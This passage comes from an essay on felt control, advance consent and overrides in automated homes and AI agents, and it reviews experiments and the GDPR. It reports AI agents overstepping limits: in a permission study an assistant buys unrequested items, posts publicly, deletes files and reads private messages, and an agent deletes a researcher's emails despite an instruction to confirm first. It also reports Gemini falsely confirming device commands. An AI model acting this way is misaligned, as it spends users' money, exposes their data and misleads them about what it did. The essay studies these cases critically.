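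In the other three conditions, participants pressed the same button and waited equally long, but they felt less like the cause if the computer had chosen the heading. Similarly, when Nora taps "yes" to a basket of groceries that her house has put together, she has real control because she can stop the order, but she may not feel that she did the shopping. If so, she would be right, just as Berberian's participants were right that they had contributed less.

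However, the feeling of control doesn't always decrease steadily as help increases. In their second experiment, Coyle and colleagues had a computer assist people as they used a mouse. Participants kept a strong sense of agency up to a certain amount of assistance and lost much of it beyond that point.

### Robots that help

Collier and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in physical assistance. Their 24 participants used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards an object, while software that knew the target blended its own command with theirs:

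output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

At α = 0 the user steers alone, and at α = 1 the arm heads straight for the target whichever way the user pushes. If α is 0.5 and the user pushes left while the software steers forward, the arm moves diagonally. Even at α = 1, the user still controls when the arm moves and how fast with the joystick.

Each participant rated their sense of agency for one run at each of five levels of help (α), from 0 to 1. Ratings fell as α rose, mostly in the middle of the range. Runs with higher ratings also tended to have longer, less efficient paths, with a correlation of 0.52. Less help would produce both results, so the correlation doesn't mean that feeling in control made anyone less efficient.

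Participants then set α themselves, using a dial that started at 0.5. They chose to steer without help in only about 5 per cent of 192 runs, although doing so had given them the strongest sense of agency. In 20 per cent, they set α near the maximum. Over half the runs stayed around 0.5, which may reflect the starting position more than a preference. Still, few participants seem to have wanted the strongest sense of agency they could get. Potential users of such arms may differ, as most of these participants were young adults from a general research pool. Collier and colleagues mention an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, who were on average more satisfied with manual control than with full automation, although manual control took more effort.

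It also matters whose instructions a machine follows. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and rate their sense of agency from 1 to 5. The researchers' statistical model gives these ratings for someone who hasn't expressed trust in the outside party:

| Robot | Who programs or steers it | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
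| The user steers it remotely | User | 3.4 |
| It acts by itself after learning from the user's demonstrations | User | 2.5 |
| It acts by itself on a built-in program | Manufacturer | 1.5 |
| A professional steers it remotely | Outside operator | 1.4 |

Involving an outsider lowered the ratings more than automation did. People who trusted the operator rated that robot about 2.6, roughly the same as the one they could teach. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the teachable robot was also described as letting users take over with a controller, and participants may have valued the controller as much as the teaching.

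Participants' preferences depended on the task. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly favoured the two robots that act by themselves. For fetching medicines or making a snack for a child with allergies, they wanted to steer the robot and ranked the one with the built-in program last. The ratings are based on written descriptions, and 18 of the 21 participants were women, all of them under 35. Still, the ratings suggest that people can feel some ownership of an action a machine performs if it learned the action from them.

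### Balloons and the choice of a key

A weaker sense of agency may also change what people do. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) ran three experiments with a game in which players earn a little money each time they pump an on-screen balloon. Players have to decide when to stop, because they lose the money earned from that balloon if it bursts.

In the first experiment, 55 students pumped some balloons by hand and let the computer pump others until they told it to stop. The balloons that didn't burst averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 by computer. Chen and Zhang describe this as less risk-taking under automation, but more pumping wasn't necessarily reckless. The balloons burst at random between the 2nd and 45th pump. If every bursting point in that range was equally likely, a player would earn most by stopping after about 22 pumps.

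The second experiment, with 43 students, separates feeling from fact unusually well. The computer now did all the pumping, and only the way it started varied:

- The computer started by itself.
- The student had to press a particular key within two seconds.
- The student had to press a particular key but could choose when.
- The student could press any key at any time.

The students' ratings of their control over the inflation rose across these four conditions, from 3.8 to 4.1, 4.6 and 5.1 on a seven-point scale. But in all four they decided when to stop, and that decision determined their earnings. The last increase came from letting them choose a key, though their choice didn't affect the balloon.

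Students also pumped slightly more when they felt more in control, with pumps rising from 20.5 when the computer started to 21.7 when they chose the moment. Chen and Zhang infer from a statistical analysis that the sense of agency explains the effect of automation on risk-taking. That is possible, but students gave each rating after the balloon was finished, so a large balloon that had just paid out could instead have made them feel more in control.

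In the third experiment, 51 students sometimes received a warning when a balloon was about halfway to bursting. They felt more in control, and pumped more, when the warning was more likely to appear. Here the feeling had some basis, because knowing roughly when a balloon will burst helps people make better use of the stop key. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte and colleagues, 2023) had found the opposite, a stronger sense of agency when assistance was less reliable. Chen and Zhang suggest that the kind of error matters, since their system sometimes failed to give a warning, while the earlier one gave false alarms.

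### Accepting less control

In a 2003 study of mobile phone services, Louise Barkhuus and Anind Dey compared services that users set up themselves with context-aware ones, which either suggested a change or made it automatically. Participants felt less in control of the context-aware services but still preferred them. Barkhuus and Dey concluded that people will accept a good deal of automation as long as its usefulness outweighs the loss of control.

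People may feel differently about paying for such a service. *User Control in Ubiquitous Computing* reports a January 2007 study in which Sarah Spiekermann asked 266 people, most of them under 30, to imagine three products from the year 2015: a refrigerator that orders food, a car that brakes when it exceeds the speed limit, and a car that books its own repairs. Each product acts first and informs its owner afterwards. Participants rated how much control they would feel, how much they liked the product and whether they would use it. For the refrigerator, Spiekermann also asked whether they would buy it.

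People who felt more in control liked all three products more. For the refrigerator, felt control affected willingness to use it mainly through this liking, but also had a direct effect on willingness to buy it. Spiekermann concluded that people can well imagine using services that take control away from them but are less willing to buy them. Privacy concerns had hardly any influence, except for the car that sends data about its condition to a garage.

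These are correlations, and people who feel in control of most things may also like most things. Spiekermann therefore drew on an experiment from November 2005, in which people saw one of two versions of each product. The low-control version acted and then informed the user, while the high-control version suggested the action and left it to the user. The table gives average ratings from 3,675 online participants, with the low-control version first. It includes a fourth product, a desktop that switches on a camera during phone calls.

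| Product | Felt control | Willingness to use | Willingness to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 2.88 → 3.09 | 3.27 → 3.39 | 2.75 → 2.91 |
| Braking car | 2.25 → 2.92 | 3.12 → 3.28 | not asked |
| Self-servicing car | 2.61 → 3.06 | 3.37 → 3.54 | not asked |
| Desktop | 2.76 → 2.88 | 3.28 → 3.34 | 2.58 → 2.67 |

More control raised every figure, but most of the increases were very small. For the refrigerator, willingness to buy rose by 0.16 and willingness to use by 0.12, and these increases are too close to show that control matters more for buying than for using. Among another 200 people, who answered on paper and resembled the German population more closely, the two refrigerators scored almost exactly the same on felt control and willingness to buy. Spiekermann's finding about purchases therefore depends mainly on the correlations for one hypothetical refrigerator.

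Owners can veto every order if their refrigerator asks first, but not if it orders without asking. Surprisingly, this large difference in control changed the online ratings of felt control by only a fifth of a point. Each participant saw only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. A household that buys such a refrigerator is in much the same position, since it lives with one model and may never find out what another would have let it decide.

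### More control from fewer questions

People can even feel more in control when they have less say. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 Americans used an agent that wrote messages for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Participants had supplied real information about themselves, including things they didn't want the group to know. A third had to approve every message, a third could only watch, and the rest had to approve only messages that a separate model flagged as possibly revealing something sensitive. The researchers also varied how much of the information the agent could use.

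People whom the agent consulted only about risky messages said they felt more in control than those who approved every message, and they had fewer privacy concerns and more trust in the agent. The researchers suggest that constant requests for approval tire people out and shift responsibility onto them. Fatigue seems unlikely here, because the agent sent an average of five messages per person. Perhaps being asked only when something is at stake also reassures people that the agent is looking out for them.

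That reassurance was only partly justified. The detector missed about 16 per cent of the messages that disclosed sensitive information, and under this arrangement those went out without review. People who approved every message could have stopped them, but only if they noticed the problem. Sixty-two per cent of those who approved everything correctly identified leaks, compared with 68 per cent of those whom the agent consulted selectively and 58 per cent of those who only watched. These figures cover only the participants whose agent could use everything they had supplied. There were about 50 in each group, so chance could easily produce a gap of six points, and the experiment is better evidence of how much control people felt than of how vigilant they were. A newer model that the researchers tested as a detector missed only about 4 per cent of leaks, though it raised more false alarms. A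 better detector would make the feeling of control more justified, but users would still depend on it to decide which messages they see.

Controls that do nothing are the extreme case. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues studied settings that claimed to adjust a social media feed. Some worked, and others changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked, and they often blamed themselves when the results weren't what they expected. Satisfaction isn't quite the same as feeling in control, but the self-blame suggests that people believed the settings worked.

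Dummy controls, which have no effect, work best on the inferences and choices that residents already find hardest to check. A feed is particularly suited to them because nobody knows what it would have contained otherwise. A dial for "how adventurous" a grocery order should be might also fool people, since a week's food varies anyway, but they would soon notice if a light switch did nothing.

### Regretting a good email

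People can also feel that they have lost control over something they asked for. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. In one task, it wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. Most students considered the email adequate or good, but all 20 named the missing confirmation as a risk or source of confusion, and 18 wanted a preview.

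Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, which they define as regret that an agent acted beyond what the person would have authorised, even though it made no error. On a five-point scale, the students' wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Stakes alone can't explain the difference. A mistake in picking the final version of an assignment could have affected a grade, but students could check the file before they handed it in, whereas the email had already been sent.

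In the students' scenario, however, the agent was supposed to send the email. One student admitted telling it to but still thought it should have paused for a review. This student evidently didn't think that authorising the agent to send an email meant authorising the particular email it wrote.

In the grocery example, c stood for what Nora loses when her house acts unasked, even if it orders exactly what she would have chosen. Delegation regret looks like evidence that c is above zero, but the study can't separate c from the fear of mistakes. The student who wanted a pause explained that there might have been something to add or leave out, which is a concern about errors. The survey also included a question about what was most confusing or risky about each task, which invited complaints. To isolate c, researchers could show people the email afterwards and ask those who wouldn't change a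 word whether they still minded.

### What felt control can show about autonomy

Felt control is worth measuring for its own sake. Yang, Patel and colleagues cite research that links a greater sense of control to better physical and mental health in older people, and a house that made its residents feel helpless would be a bad one even if they could override everything. A drop in felt control can also point to a real problem. The students' unease led to the discovery of a missing preview, which measuring the email's quality would not have revealed.

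Feeling in control is much weaker evidence that people have control. The students with the balloons felt more in control because they could choose a key that had no effect, while people who imagined a refrigerator felt hardly any more in control when they had an actual veto. A company that judged its products only by how in control customers felt would have reason to add pleasant but useless settings, and might see little point in a veto that customers hardly notice.

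Autonomy is even further from the feeling of control, because it includes forming one's own goals and making decisions based on them. The experiments give participants their goals, such as avoiding the other aircraft, picking up the can or earning money from the balloon. They can show whether people feel that they are pursuing a goal themselves, but not whether they would have chosen it. A weak sense of agency also doesn't have to mean a loss of autonomy, as with the tax return handed to an accountant. After a year with her automatic lights, Nora might report that the bedroom does just what she wants. According to one leading theory, people feel agency when what happens matches what they expected from their action. Nora's expectations could have adjusted to the house over that year, so a good match is weak evidence that the house has adapted to her.

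The wording of the question would also affect her answer. One of Collier's statements was that the arm moved as the person wanted, and another was that the person was causing the movement. Nora could agree with the first about her lights but reject the second, and averaging her answers would hide what is uncertain about her situation.

It would help to give people a task as well as asking them to rate their control. A researcher could ask Nora how much control she has over her bedroom lights, then ask her to make the room bright at half past eleven and keep it that way until midnight. If she can't, or needs twenty minutes to find the setting, a high rating would have overstated her control. If she manages it at once, she has control over the lights, though this wouldn't show whether she has her own view of how bright they should be.

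## Consent given in advance

Even if Nora can brighten her bedroom at half past eleven, the house does many other things that she never checks. It does them under a permission she gave when she installed the software and tapped "I agree". Consent matters because it changes what others may do. A plumber who enters her kitchen without her invitation is trespassing, even if he does the same repair as one she invited. Likewise, the house dims her lamps with her authority only if tapping "I agree" was valid consent, and otherwise she just hasn't stopped it.

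### What valid consent requires

Medical ethics and data protection law broadly agree that for consent to be valid, people must have the relevant information, understand it, agree voluntarily to something specific, and be able to change their minds. Consent to a knee operation can meet these conditions fairly easily, because the surgeon can explain the operation, it happens once, and the patient can call it off until the anaesthetic takes effect. The conditions are harder to meet for a house that senses and acts all day.

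Informing people is difficult because they can't see most of the sensors. In *Privacy by Design*, Langheinrich (2001) proposed that buildings and devices announce what they record, much as a car radio interrupts the music for a traffic report. One announcement at the front door could cover a whole office building. He noted that the owner could lawfully overstate the recording, for example by declaring that every room records sound when only some do. This would protect the owner from complaints but tell visitors little about the room they were in. The announcements also cover only data, and Nora would want to know what the house is going to do. If the software learns from her, its manufacturer can't know that in advance. The manufacturer can tell her that the lights will adapt to her habits, but it can't predict that her room will be dark by eleven.

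People can also have information without understanding it. Brey doubts that customers who trade personal data for discounts usually give informed consent, since they have little idea what a firm collects or how it could use it. Windl, Laboda and Mayer (2025), in *Designing Effective Consent Mechanisms for Spontaneous Interactions in Augmented Reality*, asked experts how people wearing augmented-reality glasses could give consent during unplanned encounters. Their suggestions included a privacy belt, physical sliders and buttons, and icons for data in the wearer's field of view. These could remind people that a device is collecting data, but it is harder to show with an icon what the device will infer from that data. Nora needs to understand any consequence that might change her answer, such as her refrigerator being able to spend $200 a week, but she doesn't need to understand the software,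 just as patients don't need to understand the chemistry of anaesthetics.

Consent must be voluntary, and Langheinrich wrote that getting it from people who have only one option "comes dangerously close to blackmailing". He imagined a public building that admits only people who accept completely unacceptable practices, and questioned whether they could really walk away. His remedy was to offer more than "take it or leave it". If an office building tracks visitors to give them directions, a visitor should be able to refuse the tracking and still come in, without the building having to switch it off for everyone else.

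The comparison with blackmail fits some cases better than others. A blackmailer threatens to make someone worse off, while a shop that offers a discount for data doesn't make customers worse off if they refuse. Nora can buy an ordinary thermostat, so a company that sells a learning one on fixed terms isn't doing anything like blackmail. But if she already owns one, and the company says it will stop working unless she accepts new terms, the company is threatening to take away something she has paid for. Tenants whose landlord installed the thermostat may have even less choice.

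Consent also needs to be for something specific. Nora could agree to one order, to orders of up to $50, or to "a personalised experience", which would cover almost anything. A family that opted in to Gemini for Home when it owned two speakers may already have agreed to its use on the camera they buy next year. Remote updates make consent even less specific, because a manufacturer can change what the software does under the same permission.

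Finally, people must be able to withdraw consent. To do this they have to remember that they gave it, which is harder the more smoothly the system runs. In a 2013 discussion of ubiquitous computing, Ewa Luger and Tom Rodden objected to treating consent as a single moment of acceptance. They wanted people to be able to return to it as part of a continuing relationship with the system. This would help with updates and forgotten permissions, but it would also take up some of users' attention.

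### Asking, setting rules and predicting

Asking before every action would get specific, up-to-date consent, but Langheinrich explained in 2001 why this would fail outdoors. Someone walking down a busy street might pass hundreds of devices that request their information, and pressing "OK" on a phone for each one would annoy even the most patient person. Brey concludes that designers have to build authorisations into the technology. People might adjust the settings on a few important devices, but would have to trust the manufacturer's settings on the rest.

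Standing rules give people more say than that. Langheinrich described an early version for the web, the Platform for Privacy Preferences. Websites would publish their privacy policies in a form that software could read, and people could tell their browser once which policies to reject, such as any that let the site use their home address for marketing. But people have to write standing rules for situations they haven't yet met.

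Software could instead predict what a person would permit. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an imagined assistant should be able to share in various situations. They built a model that predicts such decisions from a person's earlier answers and those of similar people. Its predictions were right 85.1 per cent of the time, rising to 94.4 per cent for high-confidence predictions. At 85.1 per cent, a model deciding twenty requests a day would get about three wrong. The study covered only access to data, so it doesn't show how well software could predict whether somebody wants a door unlocked.

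Correctly predicting that someone would consent is different from having their consent. If Nora's neighbour correctly predicts that she would lend him her bicycle, he should still ask before taking it. Doctors rely on what an unconscious patient would probably want only because they can't ask, whereas the occupants of a house can usually answer. The model of Wu and colleagues was right 66.9 per cent of the time even without any record of a person's own decisions. A "yes" predicted in this way would not be based on anything the person had decided.

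Langheinrich saw a related problem with digital signatures. A signature can prove that a person's key signed a statement, but not that the person knew about it, because their software agent might have signed in the background. Prediction seems easier to defend as a way to decide which questions to ask. It could also help Nora write a rule that she would then approve herself.

### A day with an assistant

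In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people limit an AI agent under different permission systems. In August 2026, 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant dealt with email and the calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon, and finished the travel plans in the evening.

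The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of the job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the user had requested, which Yan calls overreach:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding travel insurance for $12
- buying an airport lounge pass for $25
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- permanently deleting an old timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
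- reading private messages

One group had to allow or deny every action. For another group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining group set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they could let the assistant act automatically, make it ask or forbid the action. The rules did not cover five harmless actions, such as looking up the journey time to the airport, and these ran automatically.

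| | Approval of every action | Review by a model | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences between the actions, Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a reviewing model, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rules led to fewer prompts but took time to write, so the total time saved was small and could be due to chance. All three groups reported feeling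 similarly in control.

The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision for later. The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, choosing "ask" for 114, "never" for 16 and automatic action for only 10. Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. Participants therefore still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved 133 of the 199 cases of overreach put to them, or about 67 per cent. The people who had to decide on every action approved only 40 per cent. Only 15 cases of overreach ran automatically because a rule allowed them.

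These approval rates aren't quite comparable, because people who chose "never" didn't get a prompt, so the 67 per cent leaves out some of the most cautious decisions. But this can't explain the whole difference. Of all 35 people with standing rules, 19 (54 per cent) let the assistant read private messages, compared with 35 per cent of those who decided on every action. Yan also stopped assigning people at random towards the end, to enlarge the group with rules, but the gap was even larger, at 25 points, among those who had joined before then.

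Yan can't say why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. Some also changed their minds. Before the simulated day, participants had said how an assistant should handle similar actions. People who had answered "never" but later set an "ask" rule had to decide on 56 cases of overreach, and they approved 24. They may have had good reasons in those particular cases, or it may be harder to refuse a specific, plausible request than to reject the idea in general.

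Approving overreach isn't necessarily a failure of consent. Yan measures overreach against the original task, which didn't include a lounge pass, but a participant who reads the assistant's request to buy one for $25 and approves it has consented to the purchase. As Yan points out, such approvals don't violate an "ask" rule, because the rule leaves the decision open. The result shows that people let the assistant widen its task when it asked, but it doesn't show that the assistant acted against their wishes.

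The categories also made it hard to write a good rule. Letting the assistant act automatically in all four would have permitted all seven cases of overreach, while "never" would have blocked six of the eleven actions the job required, including the ride to the airport. The ride and the lounge pass both cost money, but the user had asked for the ride and not the pass. The reviewing model could make this distinction because it had the task description, and it referred only three required actions to the user unnecessarily. But coarse categories can't be the whole explanation, because both actions involving private information were overreach. "Never" would have blocked them without blocking anything useful, yet only 10 of the 35 chose it.

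Yan suggests that software could help people work towards narrower rules. For instance, if a user keeps approving messages to one person, the assistant could suggest a rule for that person and continue to ask about others.

A firm rule also has to cover the right actions. In a separate test without participants, Yan used a language model to sort 120 software tools into categories from their descriptions. Under simulated "never" rules, the system failed to block 14 per cent of the tools it should have. Instructions alone may be even weaker. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent began deleting emails from her real inbox after she told it to "confirm before acting".

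### From an inbox to a house

Yan's participants spent about 11 minutes on an imaginary person's travel plans, with no money or messages of their own at stake. Their tendency to choose "ask" probably carries over to physical surroundings, since the drivers Zepf and colleagues surveyed also preferred approving a car's actions to being able to veto them. It is less certain that people would approve as readily at home, where they would be paying for the lounge pass themselves.

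Approving everything would be much more of a burden in a house. Participants in Yan's study who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. If a house adjusted its lights, blinds and heating 200 times a day, its owner would need about 26 minutes to approve it all, and few people would keep this up for a week.

An "ask" rule also works differently when time matters. Yan's simulated day paused for each answer, but rain can come in while Nora's house waits for her to say whether to close the skylight. If she is asleep, the skylight stays open. She would need another rule for what the house should do when she doesn't answer, and that would be the kind of standing decision Yan's participants mostly avoided.

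Many actions in a house are hard to separate into decisions. "Buy a $25 lounge pass" is a clear proposal, but a house that lets the temperature fall by two degrees over an evening may make dozens of adjustments, and somebody has to decide whether those count as one action, dozens or none. Separate permissions can also have unexpected effects in combination. A resident may agree to automatic blinds, automatic lights and lower heating when she is out, without realising that together they show people on the street when nobody is home. Guests may not have agreed to any of these permissions.

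Standing rules could still work better in a house than they did in Yan's experiment, because physical quantities make it easy to set limits. If Nora tells the house to keep the bedroom between 17 and 21 degrees and never to unlock the front door after ten, she settles thousands of later decisions, and she can check whether the house is following the rules. Yan's participants had no comparable way to set a spending limit or name the people the assistant could write to.

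### Staying enrolled

Many people have a standing arrangement without having written a rule or agreed to anything. From 2011 to 2013, the electricity utility in Sacramento, California, tested a pricing plan that charged more when demand was high. It randomly assigned households to two groups, inviting one to join the plan and telling the other that it would enrol them unless they opted out. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) compared the two groups.

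Only 20 per cent of households invited to join the utility's plan did so, but over 90 per cent of those enrolled by default stayed. An earlier version of *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* mentions that opting out took only a phone call or a visit to a website. Since the utility assigned the offers at random, about 70 per cent of households would apparently have stayed on the plan if enrolled by default but not joined if merely invited. Their enrolment therefore depended on the utility's choice of default, and we can infer very little from it about which plan they preferred.

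Fowlie and colleagues think inattention explains why people stay better than procrastination or the nuisance of leaving does. Whether households took part had strikingly little to do with how much they stood to save, even when there was a deadline for joining. The researchers add that ignoring the decision may have been rational, since a household with little to gain or lose has little reason to spend time studying electricity prices.

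But the passive households still cut their peak electricity use by about half as much as the households that had actively joined. Of every 100 households enrolled by default, the 20 that would have joined anyway and the 70 passive ones would therefore together save roughly as much as 55 active joiners. Inviting households to join would bring in only the 20. This gives utilities a strong practical reason to enrol people by default, and the lower peak demand can also benefit other customers.

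Silence can count as consent. If a friend writes that she will book a table for eight o'clock unless somebody objects by noon, and everyone reads the message, their silence is consent because they know she is asking, know what silence will mean and can easily object. Sacramento's customers could also object easily, but if they stayed mainly through inattention, many of them were not consenting.

Their later behaviour complicates this. Households that used less electricity at peak times had presumably noticed the prices, and they still didn't leave, so it seems many of them came to accept the plan. That may be enough for a pricing plan, which leaves customers in control of every switch in the house. It is much weaker support for a plan that lets a utility operate the thermostat, because accepting how a plan has worked so far doesn't authorise everything its terms permit. Some customers in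 Colorado didn't expect their utility to lock their thermostats, as it did in 2022.

### What European law covers

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the passive households' silence wouldn't count as consent. Article 4(11) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or another clear affirmative act. The regulation's introductory text rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. Under Article 7, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

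These conditions are close to the philosophical ones, but they apply to the processing of personal data, not to what a machine does with the result. Consent is also only one of six legal grounds for processing data. If Nora buys a thermostat that learns her habits, the manufacturer may be able to argue that it can process her temperature settings without separate consent because it needs them to supply what she bought. The GDPR also doesn't apply to what people do with data purely for household purposes. Nora may therefore have validly consented to the use of her data without agreeing to a dark bedroom. It is also possible that she agreed to neither and nobody broke the law.

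Rules about data still give people some indirect control, because a house can't adapt to habits it has no data on. In *Privacy, Data Protection, and the Unprecedented Challenges of Ambient Intelligence* (2008), the legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy quotes a description of surroundings "in which most adaptive decisions are taken by machines", and argues that privacy and data protection both exist to protect individual autonomy. In her view, constant monitoring and profiling can pressure people into conforming before anybody tells them to. But cutting off the data, like covering the camera, is a blunt remedy.

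Article 22 deals with decisions more directly. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

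Most of what a house does falls well below this threshold. Dimming a lamp is a fully automated decision, but it has no legal effect and little practical effect. A grocery order is less clear, since it may commit Nora to a purchase, though she may also have explicitly agreed to automatic ordering. Article 22 would apply more plausibly to a landlord's system that locks a tenant out over unpaid rent without human review. The article is poorly suited to small decisions that add up. If the house gradually changes when Nora goes to bed, she would struggle to identify one evening when it made a significant decision about her.

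The EU is revising the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. The Commission wanted Article 22 to make clear that companies may rely on automated decisions that meet its conditions even if a human could have made them. Digital rights groups opposed the change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of such groups, welcomed a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, because the text appeared to have dropped the new version of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council also wants to keep the present definition of personal data and will next negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission. The existing Article 22 applies until the EU adopts a change.

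Another part of the proposal would make standing consent more common. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that people could set their consent choices once in a browser or device, and services would have to recognise them automatically. The Platform for Privacy Preferences attempted something similar 25 years ago, but without a legal obligation behind it. The change could spare people many consent banners. Extending it to homes would help with devices that have no screen, but a single "yes" could then cover far more than the person intended.

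### Doctors and trustees

A defender of standing consent can point out that people already give general permissions in far more serious matters. A patient who agrees to an operation doesn't approve each incision, and while she is unconscious the surgeon makes many decisions she couldn't have foreseen. Trustees can buy and sell investments for years under a short document. If these arrangements are valid, it seems odd to require more specific consent for controlling a lamp than for surgery.

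This is a good argument against requiring approval for every action, since it suggests that consent can specify a purpose and its limits while leaving the individual steps open. General permission may also reflect a person's wishes better than answers to a series of prompts. Nora can think about her spending limit on a quiet afternoon, whereas a prompt may reach her while she is cooking. In Yan's experiment, the few "never" rules blocked all 31 cases of overreach they covered, but they also blocked 11 actions the job required.

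But patients and the people who set up trusts can reasonably give permission in general terms because the people they authorise have duties. Surgeons have to act in the patient's interest, and if they find something unexpected that can safely wait, they should normally wake the patient and ask. Trustees have to put the beneficiaries' interests before their own and keep accounts, and a court can remove them. The company behind Nora's refrigerator generally owes her a product that works as described, but not that kind of loyalty. Its software may also be worse than a surgeon at detecting when it has reached the limits of its permission.

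Designers and lawmakers could supply some of what is missing. A log of the refrigerator's purchases would serve the same purpose as a trustee's accounts, and the law could require companies to put their customers' interests first when buying for them. Permission could also lapse whenever a major update changed what the software could do. The manufacturer would then have to ask again, as a hospital must before performing a different operation from the one a patient agreed to. Nora might have to answer a few questions a year, which seems a modest burden.

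Patients also usually know what they want from an operation, while the house decides part of what Nora is supposed to want, and this difference is harder to remove. Standing consent is therefore most convincing when she can state the purpose and check the result, as when she tells the house to keep the pipes from freezing. It is much less convincing when she has asked only for comfort and the software decides what that means.

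The comparison also shows that withdrawing consent doesn't undo what has already been done. A patient can change her mind before an operation, but afterwards she can only ask for another operation. If Nora's refrigerator places an order on Monday and on Tuesday she cancels its permission to shop, the order is still on its way.

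## Overriding what the system has done

Nora can override the order by turning the groceries away at the door or sending them back. Overrides matter most to people who gave vague consent or none at all, since undoing an action may be their only say in it. But an override needs more than a cancel button to work.

### The parts of an override

Suppose Nora wakes at three in the morning in a cold bedroom because her house has turned the heating down. To override it, she has to notice the cold, work out that the house caused it, reach a control in time, and get the heating to respond. She also shouldn't have to repeat this tomorrow. If each of these five conditions were met nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all five would be met only 59 per cent of the time.

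People can't object to something they don't notice. The man whose Nest cooled an empty house at weekends could have changed the setting at any time, but he didn't know he needed to. Psychologists call the urge to resist a restriction reactance, and *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* suggests that AI systems may restrict people so inconspicuously that they never feel it. In *Technology Paternalism*, a speech for a German campaign group's negative awards, Tangens (2024) complained about an electric kettle that beeps whenever its owner lifts it or puts it back. Nobody can turn the beeps off or down. But she considered smooth, convenient technology more dangerous, because people don't immediately feel patronised by it. A house that beeped at every adjustment would be unbearable, so Nora probably needs a record she can look up, and a signal only for actions she is likely to mind.

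She also needs to know what caused the problem. In September 2026, Gemini stopped controlling some people's smart home devices when they used it through Android Auto, Google's software for car displays. One user had been giving such commands for months before Gemini replied that it "cannot control smart home devices through Google Maps while driving" (Horne, 2026, *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*). The reply sounds like a safety rule, but other people had similar trouble outside the car, and Horne couldn't tell whether Google had changed something deliberately or the software had a fault. A driver will wait until she has parked if she believes it is a rule, but try again if she suspects a fault. Nora's bedroom could likewise be cold because of the schedule, her partner, the electricity company or a broken boiler, and pressing "warmer" helps with only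 some of these.

The Android Auto problem also shows that people may be unable to reach a control when they need it. One user could still give the same commands in the Gemini app, but that is little help while driving. How long people have to step in depends on the action. Nora can correct a lamp at any time of night, but the students whose agent emailed a professor had no chance to intervene because they first saw the message after it was sent. If an action can't be reversed, people need a chance to stop it beforehand, through a preview or a delay.

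Even a command that reaches the system may have no effect. Shortly before the trouble in cars, people with smartwatches reported that Gemini said it had controlled their lights, air conditioners and other devices when it had not. Google said that it had fixed the problem. A false confirmation is worse than a refusal, because a person who gets a refusal will look for another way. The failure is harder to notice from a distance. Someone who has left for the weekend and tells her watch to turn off the air conditioning may not learn that it stayed on until she gets the electricity bill. Basing the confirmation on a reading from the device would be safer. Obeying a command can also create a problem. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide for companies, warns of stop commands that halt a system in an unsafe state. In a house, that might mean a garage door that stops halfway down.

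Finally, an override should last as long as the person meant it to. The Nest that added one warm-weather visit to its permanent schedule kept a correction too long. Other systems discard corrections too soon, so people have to keep making them. Nora might want more heat tonight, until she gets over her cold, or for good, and one press of a button doesn't show which. The thermostat could display "Just for tonight?" when she makes the change, and answering would take her little effort because she is already standing there.

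Many people never change the underlying rule. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, by Méndez, Meier and colleagues, examines nine years of records from 1,263 Californian households with ecobee thermostats, whose owners can donate their data to researchers. In 63.4 per cent of the households, people used only the factory's three schedules, for being at home, away or asleep, with little difference in temperature between them. Their settings didn't drift over the years, which suggests that they set up the thermostat once and didn't return to it. They can still correct the temperature on a particular evening, but the same schedule will run the next day.

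### The right to the last word

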